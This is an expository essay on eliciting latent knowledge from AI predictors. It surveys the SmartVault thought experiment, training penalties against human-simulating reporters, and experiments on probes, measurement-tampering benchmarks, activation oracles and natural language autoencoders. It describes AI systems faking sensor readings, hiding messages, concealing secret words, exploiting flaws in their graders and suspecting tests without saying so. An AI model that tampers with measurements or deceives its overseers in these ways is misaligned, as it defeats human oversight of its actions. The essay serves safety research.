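But describing the room honestly may not be the best way to get useful computation from the helper. The reporter could instead describe an imaginary room with a computer in the corner, whose output determines what happens next. The helper would have to run the computer's program to predict what happens, and that program could be any calculation the predictor needs. If the predictor and reporter could choose the program freely, almost none of the helper's time would be wasted, and the description would have almost nothing to do with the real room.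 This counterexample assumes that training finds such a trick and that the human model can carry out arbitrary calculations efficiently.

### The assumptions taken together

Most of these proposals fail only for a particular kind of predictor or world:

| What training rewards | What the counterexample assumes besides a simple, fast simulator |
|---|---|
| Fitting only one predictor | The predictor has a short description but a long translation |
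| Consistency across situations | A small model can find most human errors |
| Usefulness to another AI | A reporter can cheaply hide messages in its choice of story |
| Continuity | Nearby states can represent very different situations |
| Compressibility | A cheap approximation to the best code exists |
| Sensible responses to interventions | Facts have no fixed place in the predictor |
| Small changes between reporters | A new mode arrives suddenly and is hard to translate into the old one |
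| Helping a reasoner that uses human concepts | A false description can get more work from it than a true one |

Each round narrowed the cases in which the simulator wins. A designer who combined several penalties would fail only if all the corresponding assumptions held at once, which is less likely than any one of them holding. But they could all hold for a predictor that deduces sentences from a few short laws. Such a predictor could have a short description, make large changes in meaning by adding the word "not", and have no fixed place for storing its conclusions.

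Combining penalties also differs from training many reporters and keeping those that agree. Agreement helps only if some of the reporters translate, and simulators will also agree if training favours one kind of simulator. For practical use, Christiano and colleagues suggest training reporters with many different penalties and rejecting a plan if any of them reports tampering. A simulator is unlikely to report tampering that no person would notice, so a single alarm is informative. The method fails if training rewards reporters for raising alarms or for disagreeing with each other.

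Most of the counterexamples also assume that simulating a person is much simpler and faster than translating. Storing a description of the predictor, hiding a message or watching for a signal makes a simulator longer and slower, so a simulator that does any of these is still preferred only if it starts with a large advantage. If specifying the translator by search keeps it within 300 bits of the simulator, as in the Game of Life example, a trick that takes 1,000 bits would make the simulator longer than the translator. The counterexamples therefore show that the penalties proposed so far don't reliably overcome a large enough simulator advantage, but they don't provide independent evidence that translation is hard to select.

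Friedl and colleagues' impossibility theorem covers only indifferent training strategies. A penalty on a reporter's internal workings is meant to remove that indifference, so the theorem doesn't rule out a better penalty.

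## What reporters trained on real models have learned

Designers would not need a better penalty if ordinary training already tended to produce translators. In 2021, Christiano proposed testing this on existing models. Researchers would train a model to answer honestly where people can check its answers, then see whether it stays honest where they can't.

For such a test, the experimenters need to know the answers they keep out of training. The translator and the simulator must also disagree on some test questions, because otherwise a good score can't show which one training produced. Researchers have mostly arranged this by making a model's output or sensor readings conflict with the information it represents internally.

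### Alice and Bob

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) built such a gap into 96 language models. They trained a separate copy of each of eight models, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, on each of 12 sets of questions with two possible answers. Each copy learned to answer correctly when the prompt names Alice and to make a systematic mistake when it names Bob. For example, Bob accepts a sum if its first digit is one too high, and he places a city in the northern hemisphere if it is in the eastern one.

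The researchers then trained linear probes on prompts that name Alice and tested them on prompts that name Bob. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the numbers in one layer of the network. The model's output is correct on prompts that name Alice, so a probe could fit the labels by tracking either the truth or what the model was about to output.

A probe's score is the chance that it ranks a random true statement above a random false one, so guessing scores 0.5. On questions where Alice and Bob disagree, a probe that tracks the truth scores 1, and a probe that tracks the answer of the person named in the prompt scores 0.

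On the hardest quarter of the questions, a probe trained on Bob's answers scored 0.53 on his prompts, and one trained on Alice's answers scored 0.87 on hers. The best probe trained only on Alice's easiest questions scored 0.79 on Bob's hardest, closing about 75% of the gap between those two scores. When the test questions were no harder than the training questions, it closed 89%.

The model has to work out the correct sum to reproduce Bob's mistake about addition, but it needs only the longitude to reproduce his mistake about hemispheres. The best probe still closed 92% of the gap on hemispheres, compared with 81% on addition, so these models represented the truth even when they didn't need it to give Bob's answer.

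Probes on middle layers usually tracked the truth, but probes on later layers sometimes tracked the model's output. Mallen and colleagues therefore used the earliest layer whose probe did nearly as well on Alice's questions as the best layer's probe. This rule needs no labels for Bob's prompts, though they proposed it partly because they had seen middle layers generalise better.

They also tried methods that need no labels, such as looking for a direction in the network's activity that assigns opposite values to a statement and its negation. These probes rarely tracked Bob's answers, but they were less accurate. Training them on all the questions, including the hard ones, made them worse, and one went from closing 54% of the gap to closing 15%. On one model, varying the wording reduced the label-free probes' performance to about zero, while the supervised probes still worked. Anthropic has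 since compared label-free methods with methods trained on easy tasks and applied to harder ones, and expects most methods of both kinds to run into difficulties.

An alarm may be easier to build than a truth probe. Mallen and colleagues recorded the outputs of probes on every layer for Alice's easy questions, then flagged any later case whose outputs fell far outside that pattern. The method separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard questions with a score of up to 0.95.

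The experiment doesn't completely separate a translator from a human simulator, because Alice supplies the training labels and is never wrong. A probe that always reported what Alice would say, regardless of who the prompt names, would get a perfect score. The results are evidence that the probes don't follow the model's output or the named speaker. A harder test would use a labeller who is right about every training question but predictably wrong about some test questions.

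### Three sensors in a toy vault

One of the four datasets in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) resembles the SmartVault more closely. It consists of short Python programs in which a vault starts with a diamond, and a protector and a robber each take some actions. Three measurements follow: how shiny the contents are, how hard they are, and whether the vault's printed description contains the word "Diamond".

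In one program, the protector puts a hard rock in the vault and rewrites two of its functions so that they always report a diamond's shine and the word "Diamond". The robber then takes the diamond, and all three measurements still look right.

The researchers trained a model with 350 million parameters to predict the measurements, including the faked ones. They had 5,000 trusted programs, in which the measurements were always correct, and 20,000 untrusted ones, in 10% of which the measurements were successfully faked. The training data did not label the fakes.

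The score is the chance that a classifier ranks a real diamond above a fake when all three measurements are positive. A reporter that relied on the sensors would rank them no better than chance and score 0.5. It might do a little better if the model is less certain of the measurements in the faked cases.

In one technique, the researchers trained a probe to recognise failed tampering, hoping it would also recognise tampering that succeeded completely. They identified failed tampering by looking for disagreement among the three measurements, which probably means that something has interfered with at least one of them. The technique can't work if tampering never fails, or if failed attempts look nothing like successful ones.

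Four techniques beat the simple baselines on the vault programs, though the paper's accounts of how close they came to a probe trained on the true answers conflict. Results on the other datasets were weaker. On stories in which an AI must reach a profit target and sometimes fakes the bank's website instead, the tampering probe did best but was far from perfect. Some probes trained on the trusted stories scored below 0.5, worse than a reporter that relied on the measurements. No technique closed much of the gap on another dataset, which contains programs that pass all their tests but are wrong.

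A person who read one of the vault programs carefully could see how the theft worked. The dataset therefore tests whether a reporter can state what happened rather than what the sensors show, but not whether it can translate unfamiliar concepts.

### Oracles that answer in English

A linear probe detects only the property it was trained to detect. Activation oracles are closer to the general reporter described in the 2021 report, because they are language models that take another model's internal activity as input and answer questions about it in English. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained copies of several models as oracles on about a million examples. Some examples were questions about instructions the model had received, and others were yes-or-no questions about a text. In the rest, the oracle had to predict the words before or after the point where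 the researchers had recorded the activity.

The researchers then applied the oracles to models changed by further training. Twenty of these had each learned to hint at a secret word without ever stating it, and they gave harmless replies when asked for the word directly. An oracle given the activity recorded on such prompts named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. The prompts and replies contained almost no clues to the word, so most of the correct answers probably came from the model's state.

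Another test used models that had learned the tastes of 100 fictional people. The prompt contained only a name, and the oracle had to say, for example, what that person's favourite food was. The oracles for open models were right about 14% of the time, and the one for Claude Haiku 3.5 was right 35% of the time. An untrained copy of an open model scored about 5%, a rough estimate of accuracy from guessing.

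The open models themselves answered correctly over 80% of the time when asked directly, so their oracles recovered only a small part of what the models could report. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the activity may not have contained the facts in a robust form, because the same models did little better than chance on yes-or-no questions.

The oracles often guess wrong, and their training doesn't teach them to express doubt. Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, compared five ways of estimating an oracle's confidence on the secret-word task. The best was to give the oracle a list of possible words and have it score each one. The SmartVault's owner could do this for "Is the diamond there?", which has two possible answers, but couldn't list every way of tampering with the camera.

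### Recovering the text and answering from it

An oracle can answer correctly without using any of the model's conclusions. It can reconstruct the words the model has just processed from the model's activity, then answer as any reader of those words would. Researchers call this text inversion. It closely resembles what a human simulator does with the predicted footage.

One way to check for text inversion is to give another system only the text. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) did this on datasets that earlier work had used to evaluate tools that read a model's activity. The text-only system matched or beat those tools, so success on these datasets is no evidence that a tool reads anything beyond the text.

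*Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* tested publicly released oracles and attributed many of their apparent successes to text inversion. The oracles' answers were often too vague to disprove, and when the researchers pressed for specifics, they gave confident but made-up answers. *Building Better Activation Oracles* reported modest but significant improvements from training on text the model itself produced and choosing questions that text inversion can't easily answer.

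*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) instead makes text inversion explicit. Its system first reconstructs the source text from the activity of the model being studied, and a separate model then answers questions about the reconstruction. People can inspect the reconstructed text, which makes invented content easier to catch. But the answers are by design what a reader would conclude from that text, so the method will probably miss any conclusion the studied model has reached that a reader would miss.

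Oracles can also fail to report what they could find. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes the information present in a model's activity from what an oracle reports. A forum post with nearly the same title describes oracles trained on the activity of models with a secret word. These oracles could find the word but did not reveal it.

### Training on false descriptions

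Natural language autoencoders use one model to describe a network's activity and another to rebuild that activity from the description. Their first labels are Claude's guesses, made from the text alone, about what a model reading that text would be thinking.

*How robust are natural language autoencoders* tests what happens when those guesses are wrong. The researchers trained one autoencoder on Claude's normal guesses and another on descriptions that Claude had tried to make entirely false. After full training, the first accounted for 70% of the variation in the activity and the second for 68%, yet 99.3% of the second autoencoder's claims still failed a check against the text. The first one's share of true claims also fell from 21% to 7.6% while it trained for reconstruction.

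Training did remove a different kind of error. In another version, every initial description ended with a call to destroy Carthage, and this sentence disappeared within the first 100 of about 780 training steps. Because it was the same in every description, it took up space without helping the second model reconstruct the activity. The false statements varied with the text in ways the second model could learn to decode. This supports the main argument of *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, that a description can identify an activity pattern without describing it correctly.

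The false descriptions still nearly always quoted the text's last word correctly. An autoencoder trained only on the final paragraph of each normal description, which is about that word, accounted for 67% of the variation. So the rest of a description may be almost entirely wrong without much effect on the reconstruction.

A similar tool by Chalnev picked the right activity pattern out of 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, according to *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*. Linear probes were still better at classifying the same activity.

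Anthropic's own autoencoder for Claude Opus 4.6 is more accurate than these small ones. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports that 64% of its claims about the theme of a text were true, compared with 28% of its claims about particular people or things and 24% of its claims about details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims that recurred at several nearby words were more likely to be true, and they advise reading the descriptions for themes. All these figures are for claims about the text, which anyone can check. Nobody has a comparable figure for claims about what the model is thinking.

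### Evidence from the model's state

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concede that a language model given the full text would probably do well on all five of their main accuracy tests. Cases where the text doesn't suggest the answer are more informative. For example, an early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to an English prompt. The descriptions mentioned Russian long before the reply began, and before anything in the prompt plausibly hinted at it. The researchers later found faulty training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the replies.

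They also looked for signs that the model suspected, without saying so, that it was being tested. The descriptions showed this suspicion in more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those 10 the model never voiced it. But a careful reader can also tell many tests from ordinary use, so a simulator might produce similar figures.

In another experiment, the researchers added a pattern associated with being tested to the model's internal activity, without changing the prompt. The descriptions then mentioned tests more often, and subtracting the pattern made them mention tests less often. Since the prompt stayed the same, the tool must have been responding to the model's state. The experiment doesn't establish whether the pattern amounts to a belief about being tested, which is a question about the translation map.

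Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran an audit exercise on a model that had learned to exploit known faults in the system that scored its answers, for example by adding chocolate to recipes. AI investigators with access to the descriptions could identify this motive without seeing the model's training data. The descriptions sometimes named the fictitious study where the model had learned about the faults.

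However, the describing model had started as a copy of the model under investigation, so its own parameters already contained traces of that study, and it may have drawn on them for part of the explanation. A describer that starts as a copy can also miss problems in the original. *Activation oracles significantly underperform* reports that oracles trained from a model that already had an odd habit rarely identified it. Some unwanted behaviours appear early in training, so designers can't count on having an earlier version without them to start from.

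### Use in practice

Anthropic used its autoencoder in the safety audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before release, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues plan to check in future audits whether a model suspects it is being tested without saying so. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, calls it increasingly urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy methods that monitor a model's internal activity directly, because more of a model's thinking may be absent from its written reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

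The known error rates are too high for such a tool to be the only safeguard. An investigator can use a description as a lead and check it by other means, as the researchers did with the Russian replies. But when no other check is available, the SmartVault's owner would have to act on the statement that the diamond is safe.

Compute is another limit. An autoencoder writes about 500 tokens (words or parts of words) for each internal state it describes, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it infeasible to describe every state during a large training run. Linear probes need much less compute, but someone has to decide in advance what they should look for.

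### Models that learned from people

All the language models in these experiments learned largely from human writing. Representing the categories people use helps a model predict such writing, so the mismatch with human concepts should be mild. It was probably even milder for the quirky models, because their training included the correct answers under Alice's name.

The translations were correspondingly short. Mallen and colleagues' best probe reads one layer twice, once with each possible answer. For a model with 7 billion parameters and 4,096 numbers per layer, that takes about 8,000 weights, roughly a millionth of the model's size. The probes also closed more of the gap on more capable models. The worst-case argument holds only if translations get longer as predictors improve, and there is no sign of that here. But these models all learned from similar text, and the questions were about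 things people already have words for, such as sums and hemispheres.

The experiments therefore support optimism about models that share most of our concepts. They provide little evidence about a predictor whose variables match none of our concepts, because no experiment varied how much a model's variables differed from ours.

The network that learned to forecast planetary orbits without Newton's law would allow a more direct test, because the simulation records every hidden quantity. Researchers could add an unseen planet to some of the simulated systems, retrain the network, and get labels from an astronomer who notices the unseen planet only when it passes close to a visible one. The translator and a simulator of that astronomer would disagree whenever the unseen planet's pull was too weak for the astronomer to notice but strong enough to change the network's forecast.

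## Whether to design for the worst case

Experiments can only test reporters on predictors that researchers have already trained, but Christiano and colleagues want a method that works for every predictor that training might produce. The worst-case argument depends on this requirement, which a length penalty fails if even one conceivable predictor has a long enough translation.

### The builder and the breaker

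Christiano and colleagues organise their research as a game. A builder proposes a training strategy. A breaker describes a world in which it might fail, including how the predictor works internally and how people label the data. The builder says what the reporter should do in that world, and the breaker describes a bad reporter that training could produce instead. If the builder can't answer this, they need a new strategy. Otherwise the breaker has to find a new counterexample.

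The breaker's world can be unlikely, as long as it is logically consistent and physically possible. But the failure has to be clear, meaning that the reporter gives a plainly wrong answer to a question that the model understands and knows the answer to. A thief who quickly swaps the diamond for a fake and runs off with the original makes a good test case, but one who replaces the diamond's atoms one by one over many years does not, because the right answer is less obvious.

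The builder can ask for more detail and look for a contradiction, or argue that training would still produce the desired reporter. Christiano once considered an AI that predicts everything by simulating atoms. This story was inconsistent, because the AI's own computer is part of the world and can't run a detailed simulation of itself. The repaired story, in which the AI takes shortcuts in some places, was just as troubling, because the AI could still describe the world at a lower level than people do, or in terms alien to them.

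Both players usually leave details vague, on the understanding that they could supply them if asked. The Game of Life example is unusually exact.

One counterexample eliminates a strategy, but nothing in the game can prove that a strategy works. At best, the builder finds a strategy that nobody can break despite trying hard, and researchers would then test it in practice. Christiano and colleagues would also learn a lot from a test case that defeated every strategy they could think of, since it would undermine their intuition that the problem has a solution.

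### Reasons to plan for an unlikely predictor

The main reason to design for the worst case is that methods relying on AI being unable to outsmart people may work well at first and then fail soon after AI becomes superhuman in some important area. Clear warnings may come only when the danger is close, and fast progress would leave little time to develop a replacement. Christiano and colleagues also expect strong incentives to build systems like the SmartVault if those systems turn out to be effective, so they don't want to rely on everyone choosing a safer design.

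Working on paper also lets researchers examine many strategies in the time it would take to implement one, and study failures that current models are too weak to exhibit. According to one comment on *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment*, the worst case is often far easier to think about than realistic cases. Researchers need only one consistent story for a counterexample, but they would have to know what networks tend to learn to estimate how a method will usually perform.

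Christiano and colleagues admit that no trained network will reason with a single large Bayes net, but they expect real predictors to do something similar at least some of the time. They would find it strange if a method worked on messy networks and failed on a simple one. They think messiness might only delay the failure until models are larger. In their simplified example, a method that works for Bayes nets with up to 10⁹ parameters might keep working for a realistic AI with up to 10¹², because most of that AI's parameters don't describe one unified model of the world.

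This is a good reason for suspicion, but a method could still depend on a property that trained networks have and an arbitrary Bayes net lacks. For instance, the proposal to train a sequence of reporters fails only if a predictor suddenly acquires a new way of predicting. If gradient descent nearly always changes networks gradually, that proposal could lose the game and still work in practice.

*Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* defends pessimistic assumptions by comparing them to those in cryptography. Cryptographers assume that an eavesdropper reads every message. Usually nobody does, but a code that is secure under this assumption is also secure in milder conditions. If no such code existed, cryptographers would know that they had to keep eavesdroppers away by other means. Similarly, if no reporter could work for every predictor, designers would know that they had to check or control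 what kind of predictor they had.

### Possible failures and likely ones

The same post distinguishes a process that searches for failures from one that might stumble on them. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that one plan in a million fools the camera and scores higher than any honest plan. A planner that tries ten million plans will almost certainly find one. Suppose also that one training run in a million produces a predictor that nobody can translate. A developer who trains one predictor will almost certainly avoid getting one of these, because gradient descent doesn't select for alien variables. It therefore matters more how common such predictors are than whether they are possible.

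Christiano and colleagues did not say that these worst cases are common. They thought a deep mismatch between an AI's physics and ours was unlikely. Messy models worried them more, but they also found it plausible that AI systems will think in mostly familiar terms. They cautioned that being confident of this may show a lack of imagination.

Gradient descent could still produce alien variables, even though it selects only for better prediction. If unfamiliar variables predict better than human ones, training will tend to move towards them. The evidence from existing networks is too mixed to show how often this happens.

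A planner can also exploit a predictor that is alien only in some situations. Suppose a reporter translates faithfully for 99.9% of plans and simulates a human for the rest. Among ten million plans, it would simulate a human for 10,000. If plans that stop the thief are rare, the search may well settle on one of those 10,000 for which both the camera and the reporter wrongly indicate that the thief was stopped. So even someone who wants a method only for typical predictors has to consider the worst plans a planner could find.

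*Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* also discusses where research does the most good. Suppose the chance p of avoiding disaster follows a logistic curve, rising with progress in alignment and falling with the difficulty of the problem. The benefit of a little extra progress is then proportional to

p(1 − p).

This value is 0.25 when p is 50% and about 0.01 when p is 99%, so the same progress is worth about 25 times as much in the harder situation. Someone who expects things to go well should therefore work on scenarios that are worse than they expect. But the value is just as low when p is 1%, so this argument favours moderately bad scenarios over the worst one imaginable.

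### Objections to the game

Many machine-learning researchers told Christiano and colleagues that theoretical work on alignment lacks good feedback and is too weakly connected to real risks. Christiano and colleagues share many of these concerns, but reply that their game provides feedback. They rarely end up unsure whether a counterexample defeats a strategy, and they count an idea as a failure if they can't make it precise.

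*Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion* describes a less strict version of the game, in which the builder may claim only that a strategy will probably work. The builder can then answer a counterexample by stating an assumption that makes it improbable, and the two players can argue about that assumption.

A commenter on that post objected that the game leads people to assume one speculative danger after another until they are exploring a tiny, contorted part of the possible solutions. The commenter's example was an AI rewarded for approaching a diamond. A breaker will point out that the rewards also fit an AI that models the reward process and tries to manipulate it. The commenter conjectured that early training would instead build on the network's existing concept of a diamond, and wanted to learn which training conditions make this happen.

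The post's author replied that the builder could run such an experiment, but doubted that its results would apply to much more capable systems. The commenter then agreed that the criticism applied to how people tend to play the game, not to the game itself. They still disagreed about how much people can learn about future networks from present-day networks, which playing the game can't settle.

### Two hopes

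Christiano and colleagues had met nobody who both expected dishonest reporting to be a problem in practice and was content never to fix it. Never fixing it would mean, for example, letting AI systems run a factory in Tanzania with no way to find out whether it was making tiny drones to kill everyone. They thought people optimistic about alignment were implicitly relying on one of two hopes.

One hope is that honest reporting will prove easy, even for arbitrarily intelligent AI. Training on questions that people can answer might generalise to harder ones, or interpretability might reveal what a model knows. Experiments on language models that learned to make systematic mistakes give this hope some support, but only for models that learned largely from human writing.

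The other hope is that the problem arises only with superintelligent AI, and that weaker systems will suffice for long enough. People would train them with methods such as debate. These systems could then help make the world safer, perhaps by solving alignment themselves.

*Can we safely automate alignment research?* argues cautiously for something like the second hope. It presents research that people can evaluate with experiments or formal methods as the most promising kind, and proposes using a great deal of it to help automate more conceptual research. This plan is hard to apply to faithful translation, because nobody has a formal test of faithfulness and, in the cases that matter most, people can't check the answers by experiment.

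Christiano's *Returning to ARC* (2026; ARC is the Alignment Research Center) gives another reason not to leave everything to future AI. He expects that if existing methods fail, the time available for finding new ones will be chaotic and human attention scarce. AI will speed up much of the work, but its conceptual research may still be optimised for looking good in the short term, and people may struggle to judge it quickly enough.

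Theory could help under either hope. Researchers who know how a training method would fail can decide what to measure in experiments, and knowing when debate stops revealing what an AI knows would help them judge how far to trust the weaker systems.

### The forecasts of 2021

In the 2021 report, Christiano gave perhaps a 50% chance that the problem can be solved in the worst case, and a 25% chance of major progress within a year that would qualitatively change the picture. His co-authors had different views, but the team was optimistic that by the end of 2022 they would be much closer to solving the problem, or would at least better understand what made it hard.

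They were much less sure how much solving the translation problem would help. It might remove 50% of the remaining difficulty or only 5%. The rest comes largely from predictors that learn while they run. Such a predictor might build a new model of part of the world, which a reporter trained to read the original predictor might not be able to read.

The contest in early 2022 produced many proposals but no worst-case solution. The Alignment Research Center said several entries contained ideas that were new to it, but most explored approaches it had already considered. It had underestimated how much the proposals would converge. The convergence could mean that there are few promising approaches, or that the 2021 report had steered entrants towards the same ones.

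Five years after the report, nobody has found a worst-case solution or shown that one is impossible. This is little evidence for or against Christiano's forecasts, because an event given a 25% chance probably won't happen, and his 50% forecast had no deadline.

### From reporters to explanations

After the contest, the Alignment Research Center looked for a more general way to explain why a network behaves as it does. At one stage, it described its work as an attempt to combine mechanistic interpretability with formal verification, which uses proofs to establish what a program will do. A staff member at the Center wrote that its theoretical and conceptual progress in 2025 was the fastest since at least 2022.

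The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) gives one researcher's account of the current plan, which centres on estimating how a network will behave without relying on samples of its behaviour. The estimates are made from the network's weights, without assuming that unexamined cases resemble examined ones. The researcher calls this kind of estimator mechanistic but admits that the term has no clear definition.

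An example from arithmetic shows the difference. Each whole number up to 2³⁰ scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, and the task is to estimate the average score. If 520 of 1,000 randomly chosen numbers score +1 and 480 score −1, sampling gives an estimate of 40/1,000, or 0.04. A mechanistic estimator could start from the assumption that the two scores are equally common and that knowing one number's score doesn't help predict another's. It would then adjust only for the 1,000 numbers it has checked, which gives 40/2³⁰, or about 0.00000004.

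The same caution applies to a reporter. Even if it answered 1,000 training questions honestly, someone making a mechanistic argument may not simply assume that it will answer the next one honestly.

The plan's central conjecture, the Matching Sampling Principle, is that for any architecture and any degree of precision, some mechanistic estimator performs at least as well as sampling, on average over random networks of that architecture. The Center already has an estimator that beats sampling for multilayer perceptrons (a simple kind of network) with random weights.

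This is a claim about the average case, and trained weights are far from random. The Center hopes to handle trained networks by giving the estimator a description of the structure that training has created. Weights that look very unusual among all possible weights might then look typical of networks with that structure. The researcher concedes that the Center does not yet fully understand even one non-trivial example of this.

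Studying only the finished network may not be enough to find the structure. Most cryptographers believe that any program can be scrambled so thoroughly that an efficient observer learns nothing from its code beyond its inputs and outputs. If a network's weights could be scrambled like this, analysing them would be hopeless in the worst case. The Center therefore plans to watch training and note each new structure as it forms. Designers can record a predictor's training history, which the game tends to leave out.

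*Heuristic explanations*, a review of the field, still lists the Center's agenda as aimed at the worst case. That description fits the agenda's goal better than its results so far, which are about random networks.

Critics doubt that such explanations can support the whole plan. A reader of *A bird's eye view of ARC's research* found the direction useful but saw only vague arguments for making it the foundation. The discussion of *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, by the former Center researcher David Matolcsi, raises a more specific problem. A search for explanations has limited capacity. It must reliably explain any scheming by the model without wasting that capacity on countless other details, even though neither the scheming nor those details affect how well the model performs.

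### Elicitation in the current plan

Christiano returned to run the Center in 2026. In *Returning to ARC*, he gives a 20–30% chance that existing methods for alignment and control will break down before AI is broadly superhuman, and he presents the Center's work as a backup for that case. For the backup to work, everything a network does must have a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely. Finding that explanation must also be not much harder than training the network, and he gives that less than even odds. He gives the Center about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals in time.

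He also states one of the main arguments against the project. In the other 70–80% of cases, existing methods could work in principle, and the danger is that developers will apply them badly. Improving how developers use those methods might do more good than inventing new ones. One commenter replied that no alignment method now in use has a real chance of working for much more capable systems. If the commenter is right, the backup is more important than it would be under Christiano's figures.

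The part of the plan closest to the 2021 problem is mechanistic anomaly detection, which tries to detect when a model gets a good result for the wrong reason, such as when the camera will show a diamond because of tampering and not because the diamond is there. The Alignment Research Center's proposal for recognising gliders by what they explain has the same aim. According to the Center, nobody has yet formulated this idea as a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and it is "mostly on the back burner" while the Center studies why models perform well at all.

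In the comments on *Returning to ARC*, Christiano says that people could ask a good estimator for the probability that something would look horribly wrong if they investigated an incident, and that this probability should rise when an AI starts trying to take over. He thinks reliable answers to such questions would provide most of what people want. But they would not cover a takeover that an investigation would fail to reveal. For that, people would need a way to refer to the causes of their observations and not just to the observations, and he says this philosophical work remains to be done. In the SmartVault, such an estimator could forecast that a jeweller will call the stone a fake, but it could not warn of a fake good enough to fool the jeweller.
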